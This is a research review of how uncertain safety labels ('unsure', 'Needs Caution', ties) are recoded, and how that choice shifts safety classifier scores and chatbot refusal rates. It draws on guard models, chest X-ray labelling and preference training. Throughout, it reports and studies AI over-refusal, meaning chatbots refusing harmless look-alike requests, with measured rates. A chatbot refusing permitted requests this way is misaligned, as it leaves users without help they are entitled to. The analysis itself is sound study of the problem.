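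Results on Aegis 2.0, the successor to the Aegis test, support this explanation. On the original test, which counts "Needs Caution" as unsafe, strict mode is 15.4 points ahead. On Aegis 2.0, which counts that label as safe, strict mode is only 3.6 points ahead for prompts (86.1 versus 82.5) and slightly behind for replies. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so the way they count "Needs Caution" may not explain the whole change.

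Other languages produce even larger reversals. On RTP-LX, a set of harmful and harmless prompts in about 40 languages, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 88.4 in strict mode and 43.5 in loose mode on the Arabic prompts. Loose mode never flags more texts than strict mode, so the drop means that the model put many prompts the test considers harmful in the controversial class. But on a multilingual test in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the same model scored 80.8 in strict mode and 91.1 in loose mode for Arabic. Across all languages in that test, it scored 78.9 in strict mode and 87.1 in loose mode. A developer who used one of these tests to choose a mode would have picked the lower-scoring mode for the other.

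The mode usually matters less for replies than for prompts. The Qwen team suggests that some test makers let borderline prompts through because they trust the chatbot to respond safely, while others prefer to block them at the start. The dog owner's question may be borderline because nobody knows who is asking, but a reply that only advises ringing a vet is harmless whoever asked.

### The value of being able to choose

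The Qwen team reports an average F1 of 90.0 for its largest model on seven sets of English prompts, but that figure uses whichever mode scored better on each set. With one mode throughout, the model averages 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a competitor that gives only binary labels. On replies, Qwen3Guard leads in both modes, averaging 83.6 in strict and 82.4 in loose, compared with 79.9 for the best competitor.

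Choosing a mode for each set is reasonable if a real developer would do the same. A developer who knows its own policy can label a few hundred examples, see which mode fits better, and keep that mode. But it can't choose after seeing the results on the texts it will have to filter. Most developers would therefore realistically score somewhere between the average for a fixed mode and the average for the better mode on each set.

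The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the controversial label, which is the closest the project comes to a controlled test of a middle category. On the seven sets of prompts, the binary version averaged 85.8. The version with three labels averaged 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 89.4 with the better mode for each set. The improvement came from choosing the mode separately for each set, since neither mode alone beat the binary version's average on prompts.

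But the comparison tested the binary version at only one cutoff. Judging by the Aegis classifiers, a developer could have made it stricter or more lenient by moving that cutoff, and might have gained just as much. A third label is easier to use than a score, because a developer can decide to block "controversial" texts without first choosing a cutoff such as 0.3 or 0.7. On replies, strict mode averaged about a point more than the binary version, mostly because it scored better on the written reasoning that some models produce before answering.

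The method has held up reasonably well. *Exstill* (November 2026) compared six classifiers, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was still the strongest, slightly ahead of a newer one of the same size.

### Five rules for a doubtful X-ray

These safety tests can't show which recode rule is correct, because each test already uses its own rule. The comparison is clearer in medicine, where doctors can re-examine a doubtful X-ray and decide whether a disease is probably there. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) trained the same kind of image classifier with five different rules for uncertain labels and checked each version against the majority view of three radiologists.

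The training data consisted of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. A program read the radiologists' original reports and marked each of 14 findings as positive, negative or uncertain. If a report mentioned a finding several times, one positive mention outweighed any uncertain ones, as in Aroyo and colleagues' later rule for combining sixteen safety answers.

The simplest rule ignored uncertain labels. An X-ray with an uncertain label for one finding still contributed its definite labels for the others. The second rule set all uncertain labels to zero (negative), and the third set them all to one (positive). The fourth rule was called self-training. The researchers trained a classifier without the uncertain labels, had it estimate a probability for each of them, and then trained again on those estimates. The fifth rule made "uncertain" a separate class during training. To get a final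 answer, the researchers dropped that class and compared only the other two. If the classifier gave 30% to positive, 20% to negative and 50% to uncertain, the result was 30 / (30 + 20), or 60% positive.

They measured success by the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to an X-ray with the finding than to one without it. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Like the area under the precision-recall curve, it depends on how the classifier ranks the X-rays, so a classifier can't improve its result just by becoming stricter.

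| Rule for uncertain labels | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | Consolidation (filled air spaces) | Edema (fluid in the lungs) | Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| Set to zero | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Set to one | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| Self-training | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
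| Own class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

The rules had almost equal average scores over the five findings, from 0.889 to 0.895, but they differed on individual findings. Setting uncertain labels to one was best for atelectasis and worst for consolidation. For an enlarged heart, giving uncertain labels their own class was best and ignoring them was worst.

Irvin and colleagues attribute this to what radiologists meant by uncertain wording. A radiologist who wrote "possible atelectasis" was usually naming the most likely explanation for the image, so treating the uncertain label as positive was mostly right. Reports also often said that a shadow might be either atelectasis or consolidation, and the program then marked both as uncertain. When radiologists reviewed such cases, they often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not, so a rule that treats both uncertain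 labels the same way would get one of them wrong.

Uncertain labels for an enlarged heart had other causes. Many came from borderline cases such as "minimal cardiac enlargement". A classifier that ignores these labels is never trained on the hardest cases, while one with a separate class for them can learn what borderline hearts look like. Other uncertain labels came from phrases such as "stable" or "unchanged", which don't indicate the heart's size, because an unchanged heart may have been enlarged in both X-rays.

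The evidence for these explanations is uneven. The test covered only 200 patients, and the gap between the best and worst rules was statistically significant only for atelectasis and an enlarged heart. Even there, the researchers compared the highest and lowest of five scores, which tends to exaggerate the difference. For consolidation, the apparent harm from setting uncertain labels to one could be chance. A real effect would make sense, though, because only 6.8% of the labels were positive and 12.8% were uncertain, so about two-thirds of the examples treated as positive would have been doubtful.

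These proportions may also explain why recoding affected the ranking of X-rays but hardly affected NVIDIA's ranking of texts. For atelectasis, counting uncertain labels as positive doubles the share of positive examples, from 15.6% to 31.3%. In the Aegis data, counting "Needs Caution" as unsafe increases the number of unsafe labels by only about a quarter. Another possible reason is that Llama Guard had learned to rank unsafe texts before NVIDIA trained it further.

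Later researchers don't always apply the rules the same way. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) describes the "ignore" rule as leaving out every record with any uncertain finding. This would also discard the record's definite labels for other findings, which the original rule kept. In safety data with sixteen questions per conversation, a developer could similarly lose fifteen usable answers because of one "unsure".

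### Doubtful texts and doubtful raters

A middle category describes the text and not the rater, so people with the same information should choose it for much the same texts, and a classifier can learn to recognise those texts. NVIDIA's classifiers, which could also predict "Needs Caution", seem to have learned this to some extent. They rarely predicted it on SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is plainly dangerous, but predicted it more often on OpenAI's dataset, which contains many borderline cases.

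An "unsure" answer also depends on what the rater knows. Suppose lay raters press "unsure" on 300 replies about drug doses for pets, and a vet would call 270 of them safe and 30 unsafe. A classifier that learns to treat them all as unsafe will block a lot of ordinary pet advice, and one that learns to treat them all as safe will let through replies like the 30 dangerous ones. Giving "unsure" its own class would teach the classifier to recognise replies about doses, but the developer would still need the vet's labels to teach it which doses are dangerous. If the vet can't decide either, choosing between strict and loose mode is a matter of policy.

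The Aegis labels don't distinguish these two situations because raters used one label for both. Qwen3Guard's middle label is even less like an "unsure" option, since it comes from disagreement between classifiers. The X-ray labels are more like one because many of them record a doctor's own doubt, but the doctors expressed it in free text, and no other group of doctors had to give definite answers. None of the three projects can therefore show whether an "unsure" option changes raters' other answers or makes them try less hard.

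The X-ray experiment shows that the best rule for recoding doubtful answers can differ between questions, even within the same dataset. A developer with several safety questions could test this by having specialists relabel a sample of the "unsure" answers to each one. The radiologists who checked the X-rays used a form suited to this, with "uncertain likely" and "uncertain unlikely" instead of a single "uncertain" option, so each doctor could record both a doubt and a best guess.

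## From doubtful labels to refusals

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers gave only half of their raters an unsure option, trained one chatbot on each half's labels and compared how often the two chatbots refused. Researchers have tested parts of this process separately. Some trained the same model on the same examples with different labels, some kept or dropped pairs in which neither reply was clearly better, and others varied the borderline requests in the training data.

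### Labels as examples of refusing

The most direct way to turn labels into refusals is to train the chatbot on example replies. The developer pairs each request labelled "unsafe" with a refusal and each request labelled "safe" with a helpful answer, then trains the chatbot to imitate both. Suppose raters label 10,000 requests, marking 1,200 "unsafe", 800 "unsure" and 8,000 "safe". Suppose 1,000 of the requests are borderline, and the raters mark 100 of those "unsafe", 800 "unsure" and 100 "safe".

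| How the developer counts "unsure" | Refusals among all examples, % | Refusals among borderline requests, % | Refusals among the other 9,000, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| As safe | 12.0 | 10 | 12.2 |
| Dropped | 13.0 | 50 | 12.2 |
| As unsafe | 20.0 | 90 | 12.2 |

Dropping the "unsure" requests raises the overall share of refusals by only one percentage point compared with counting them as safe. Among borderline requests, it raises the share of refusals from 10% to 50% and cuts the number of examples from 1,000 to 200. The chatbot's response to a borderline request, such as a question about sedating a dog, then depends mostly on what it learned from clearer cases.

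Dropping uncertain labels seems to be common. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), which describes a collection of refusals for training classifiers, removed its "Unclear" labels because they did not describe a category. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) had two people check 185 chatbot responses to harmful requests, and left out two uncertain ratings when calculating their agreement on unsafe content. This made little difference, since the raters agreed on 182 of the other 183 responses.

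The choice matters more for requests that are meant to be borderline. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, collected harmless requests that look harmful and had three people check each candidate for the test set. The form offered "Not Sure" on three of its four questions but told workers to use it rarely. Workers who chose it on the first question could submit the task at once, so it was one of the quickest ways to finish. The researchers kept only requests with definite answers to all four questions. Their test therefore measures over-refusal on requests that people felt able to judge, and a chatbot could do well on it while handling doubtful requests badly.

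### The same replies with different labels

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) comes closest to testing whether labels alone change refusals. The study used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. To label the pairs, a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, answered questions such as whether the prompt asked for step-by-step instructions and whether the reply was a refusal. Eight written rules turned those answers into a verdict on each reply, and the reply with the better verdict was labeled as preferred.

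In one version, Llama answered the questions about each prompt without seeing a reply, and the rules used the same answers for both replies. In the other, Llama answered those questions again alongside each reply, and its answers often changed with the reply. The two versions gave opposite labels to 65 of 465 pairs, or 14%. Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, on each set of labels and tested it on 1,319 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Gemma refused 40.8% of them when trained on the first set, 3.0 points less than when trained on the second (95% interval 1.8 to 4.2). It refused about 85% of 655 toxic requests with either set.

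They then compared the first set with labels that Llama gave when asked directly for a verdict. The two sets disagreed on 93 of 443 pairs, and the model's refusal rate on harmless requests differed by 5.1 percentage points, again with no detectable difference on toxic ones. Reversing 65 labels changed the number of harmless requests refused by about 39, and reversing 93 changed it by about 67. A developer with 8% "unsure" answers could easily change a similar share of its labels by switching recode rules. But this result comes from one model and a small, selected set of pairs, most of which contrasted a helpful answer with an unjustified refusal.

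Neither comparison included doubtful pairs. Lyu and Rahmani had already dropped 11 pairs whose replies had equal verdicts and five that no rule covered, and they dropped another 22 from the second comparison because the judge had scored them as ties. Their check of Llama against human raters suggests that dropping doubtful cases can remove far more of one subject than of the whole set. On eight of 200 prompts, all among the 22 harmful ones about self-harm, Llama produced a refusal or a message of support instead of answering the questions. Discarding those eight would remove 4% of all the prompts but more than a third of the harmful ones about self-harm.

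In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied how they treated a middle answer. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies for toxicity on a five-point scale, then trained seven models with DPO on three versions of the ratings. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with all five points, by 0.225 with three points including "Neutral", and by 0.198 with two points after dropping "Neutral". The difference between five points and two was statistically significant, but the difference between three and two was marginal.

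Dropping "Neutral" also left fewer ratings to train on, which could explain some of the loss. All raters saw the same five-point form, so the experiment tests a rule for recoding their answers, not the effect of offering an option. The experiment measured toxicity, which a model can reduce by refusing more often, so the best result may have come with more over-refusal.

The way Ali and colleagues combined several people's ratings had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging them by 0.229, and taking a majority vote by 0.158. Using only replies on which all raters agreed reduced it by just 0.039, which is unsurprising because this rule discards about 85% of replies. Lack of data can't fully explain the majority vote's poor result, because averaging also leaves one label per reply. Unlike a vote, though, an average keeps some record of disagreement among raters.

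### "Negligibly better / unsure"

Labels can also influence refusals through a reward model. Raters compare two replies, the developer trains the reward model to give the preferred reply a higher score, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that score well. If the reward model scores refusals above answers on questions about pet sedatives, the chatbot will learn to refuse those questions.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chatbot of that year, describes a form on which raters had to choose one of two replies and then rate it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Unsure raters still had to pick a winner, and they shared the last option with raters who thought the replies were nearly equal.

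Meta used these ratings to set a margin in the reward model's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = −log σ(*c* − *r* − *m*)

Here *c* is the score of the chosen reply, *r* is the score of the rejected one, and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. The margin *m* is large for a clear preference and small for a weak one. Suppose it is 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "unsure", and that the chosen reply scores one point higher than the rejected one. The loss is then 2.13 for the clear pair and 0.31 for the unsure pair, and training pushes the clear pair's scores apart about three times as hard. Training still pushes the unsure pair's scores apart, in the direction the rater guessed.

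The margin made Meta's helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with clearly different replies. It therefore helped least on the pairs that raters were unsure about. Meta removed the margin a year later because the improvement shrank as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that developers most commonly keep the direction of a preference and discard its strength. An "unsure" choice then has the same weight as any other.

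The Llama 2 results also indicate how much information those choices contain. On Meta's safety test set, the safety reward model picked the same reply as the rater in 94.3% of "significantly better" pairs, 76.3% of "better" pairs, 65.7% of "slightly better" pairs and 55.3% of "negligibly better / unsure" pairs. Random guessing would give 50%. If the raters' choices in the last group were a mix of random guesses and choices as predictable as those in "slightly better" pairs, about two-thirds were guesses. Alternatively, the raters may have noticed small differences that the reward model had not learned to recognise.

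Unsure raters may also lean towards refusals because they feel safer. If they choose the refusal over the answer 60% of the time, a reward model that fits those choices will score refusals higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The chatbot's training favours whichever reply scores higher, so it could learn to refuse far more than 60% of such requests. Developers usually limit how far training can move a chatbot from its starting point, which would reduce the effect.

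Doubtful pairs may well include many comparisons of this kind. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that disagreements between raters in preference data often came from refusals on safety grounds. Raters also disagreed when both replies were refusals and differed only in how they declined.

### Keeping ties or dropping them

Developers often avoid the problem by leaving out close pairs. Meta, for example, filtered out pairs with similar responses before training Llama 3's reward model. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn from such pairs if its training allows for ties.

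They used a formula that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967. Let *a* and *b* be the strengths of two replies, each equal to e raised to the power of the reply's score, and let ν be a number of at least 1 that controls how common ties are. The probabilities are:

- first reply wins: *a* / (*a* + ν*b*)
- second reply wins: *b* / (*b* + ν*a*)
- tie: (ν² − 1)*ab* / [(*a* + ν*b*)(*b* + ν*a*)]

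If ν is 1, ties are impossible and the formula reduces to the standard one for preference training. With ν set to 3, as in the experiments, two equally strong replies tie 50% of the time and each wins 25% of the time. If the first reply is three times as strong, it wins 50% of the time, ties 40% and loses 10%. A tie in the training data is therefore evidence that the two scores are close, and training moves them closer together.

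Chen and colleagues tried this on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst versions as a clear pair, and the two versions with the closest scores as a tied pair. Ordinary DPO performed worse when they added the tied pairs with the slightly better version marked as the winner. With the Rao–Kupper formula, adding the tied pairs did not lower performance, and the model reached about the same quality while staying closer to its starting point.

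When trained only on clear pairs, the model usually gave one member of a new tied pair a nearly 100% probability of being better. In one set of runs, it correctly classified 87% of clear pairs but only 33% of ties, compared with 75% and 72% for the Rao–Kupper version trained on both. If chatbots behave the same way with refusals, a developer who drops every doubtful comparison may end up with a chatbot that strongly favours either refusing or answering in doubtful cases, without having chosen which.

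Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge declares a tie when the difference is too small to perceive. But a rater who lacks the facts may be unsure about two replies that differ greatly. If one recommends a safe dose and the other a lethal one, recording her doubt as a tie could teach the reward model to score them alike. *SoliReward* (2025) warns of a similar problem in video generation. It adds pairs of good videos as ties to stop a reward model from giving extreme scores that a video generator could exploit, but notes that marking unequal videos as ties makes the reward model worse at telling them apart.

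Other recent results on ties, also from outside safety, are mixed. *Reward Lightning* (2026), also about video, describes a loss that allows for ties and keeps the scores of tied pairs close together. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) codes "same as" as 0.5, the preference-training version of counting "unsure" as half. *RENEW* (2026) compared that coding with dropping ties, in models that predict what happens next in simple games. On the puzzle game Sokoban, including ties reduced a basic method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the error of the paper's own method from 0.078 to 0.085. Most differences were within the margin of error. A program identified those ties exactly, so raters' less reliable ties would probably help even less.

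### Borderline requests in the training mix

A chatbot can over-refuse even if every label is right. *XSTest* (2023), a widely used test for this, includes 250 harmless requests, such as how to blow up a balloon, that resemble harmful ones. It attributes the refusals to models being too sensitive to certain words. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing methods still explain little about why models trained on correct safety labels reject harmless queries. A better recode rule can't fix this part of the problem, but training on harmless borderline requests with helpful answers can reduce it.

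*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the size of this effect. The researchers trained two models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, on attack prompts. They then repeated the training with the same attack prompts plus an equal number of harmless requests written in the style of an attack. The ranges below cover two ways of selecting the attack prompts and, in the first column, two test sets.

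| Training data | Attack-style harmless requests refused, % | Plain harmless requests refused, % | Attacks that succeeded, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, harmful only | 74–84 | 32–36 | 2.1–3.1 |
| 8 billion, mixed 1:1 | 30–51 | 14–17 | 5.1–7.9 |
| 3 billion, harmful only | 90–94 | 44–55 | 0.9–1.1 |
| 3 billion, mixed 1:1 | 52–72 | 14–19 | 3.4–6.8 |

Mixing in harmless requests more than halved refusals of plain harmless requests, but it also more than doubled the share of attacks that succeeded. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many users send harmless requests and how many send attacks. *DataRx* (2026) reported the same trade-off after varying the share of safety examples while training three models on maths problems. Mixtures that made a model safer generally also made it refuse more of XSTest's harmless requests.

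The content of the harmless examples can matter more than their number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared about 22,000 general-purpose examples with 248 harmless requests built around phrases that tend to set off refusals. In a test on Llama 2, refusals of harmless requests rose sharply with the large set but stayed much lower with the small one, which still improved safety. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that DPO reduced refusals more when it used prompts near the model's boundary between safe and unsafe than when it used randomly chosen ones. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), adding requests with dangerous-sounding words to a mixture that already had boundary cases further lowered over-refusal on XSTest. The two kinds of example therefore seem to correct different mistakes.

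The requests that raters mark "unsure" are a good place to look for such examples, although they may not be the ones near the model's boundary between answering and refusing. Suppose a specialist reviews the 800 "unsure" requests from the earlier example and finds 600 harmless. The developer can then train the model on those 600 with full answers and on the other 200 with refusals. If the developer had dropped all 800, it would have to find or write similar requests.

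The timing and proportions matter too. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a small model learned to separate toxic prompts from seemingly toxic ones before its ordinary safety training. With 250 seemingly toxic prompts, it did best with two to three times as many toxic ones, and worse at ratios of 1:1 and 5:1. The total amount of data changed along with the ratio, so the best proportion might differ in a larger set. A recode rule that moves hundreds of doubtful requests from one group to the other also changes this ratio, perhaps without the developer noticing.

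Most of these experiments trained models on full answers or refusals. Zhang and colleagues instead wrote replies that separate a request's safe and unsafe readings, answer the safe one and explain the concern about the other. They added 1,300 of these replies to 12,000 general examples. On a hard outside test of over-refusal, the share of acceptable replies rose from 45% to 65% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 53% to 77% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both models still gave acceptable replies to at least 94% of the harmful requests in each of four safety tests. However, a safe partial answer counts as acceptable for any request, harmful or harmless, so a model that always replied this way would score 100% on both kinds of test, even if it annoyed people with ordinary requests.

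### Grading the reply instead of the request

When a chatbot is trained with a safety classifier's scores as its reward, the rule used to recode "unsure" labels in the classifier's training data can determine whether a borderline answer gets a higher reward than a refusal.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind that OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI had previously trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. In the paper's example, two prompts ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded prompt and refused the more suspicious-sounding one.

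The newer method doesn't need a yes-or-no label for the request. It first trains the model on examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. It then scores each new reply by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A reply that follows the policy gets 1 for safety, a serious violation gets 0, and a minor or borderline one gets something in between. Helpfulness can come from doing what the user asked or from offering a useful alternative. Suppose a grader is unsure whether a full dose range for the dog is safe but has no doubts about the other possible replies:

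| Reply to the dog owner | Helpfulness | Reward if doubt counts as safe | Reward if doubt counts as half | Reward if doubt counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose range | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 |
| General risks and advice to ring a vet | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the chatbot could only give the dose range or refuse, counting doubt as unsafe would train it to refuse, and counting doubt as half unsafe would train it to give the dose range. If it can also give general advice, both rules train it to do that. The owner then gets a less detailed answer under the cautious recode rule, rather than no answer.

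Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two otherwise matched models, one with refusals and one with safe-completions, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests, which could serve good or bad ends, and about as safe on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. On a four-point scale, its safe replies were slightly more helpful for harmless and ambiguous requests and more than a point more helpful for malicious ones. A bare refusal scores 1 and safety advice scores 2 or more, so the gain on malicious requests probably reflects better ways of declining. In a separate test on 620 prompts related to biological risks, including harmless look-alikes, helpfulness rose by about half a point with no loss of safety.

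GPT-5 also produced safer replies than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in much more than this training. Automated graders rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies to biology prompts, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

People who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automated graders. Three to five reviewers compared the matched models' replies to each of 2,000 prompts, mostly to check requests about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, so about 17% were ties. Dropping the ties would raise the safe-completion model's share to 64%, and counting each tie as half a win would raise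 it to 61.5%.

The method still depends on someone judging doubtful replies. The automated safety graders in these tests had to call every borderline reply safe or unsafe. The human reviewers could choose "borderline safe" or "borderline unsafe", but their scale had no midpoint or "unsure" option, so a reviewer who did not know whether a technical detail was dangerous had to pick a side. The researchers then merged the two safer ratings into "safe" and the other two into "unsafe".
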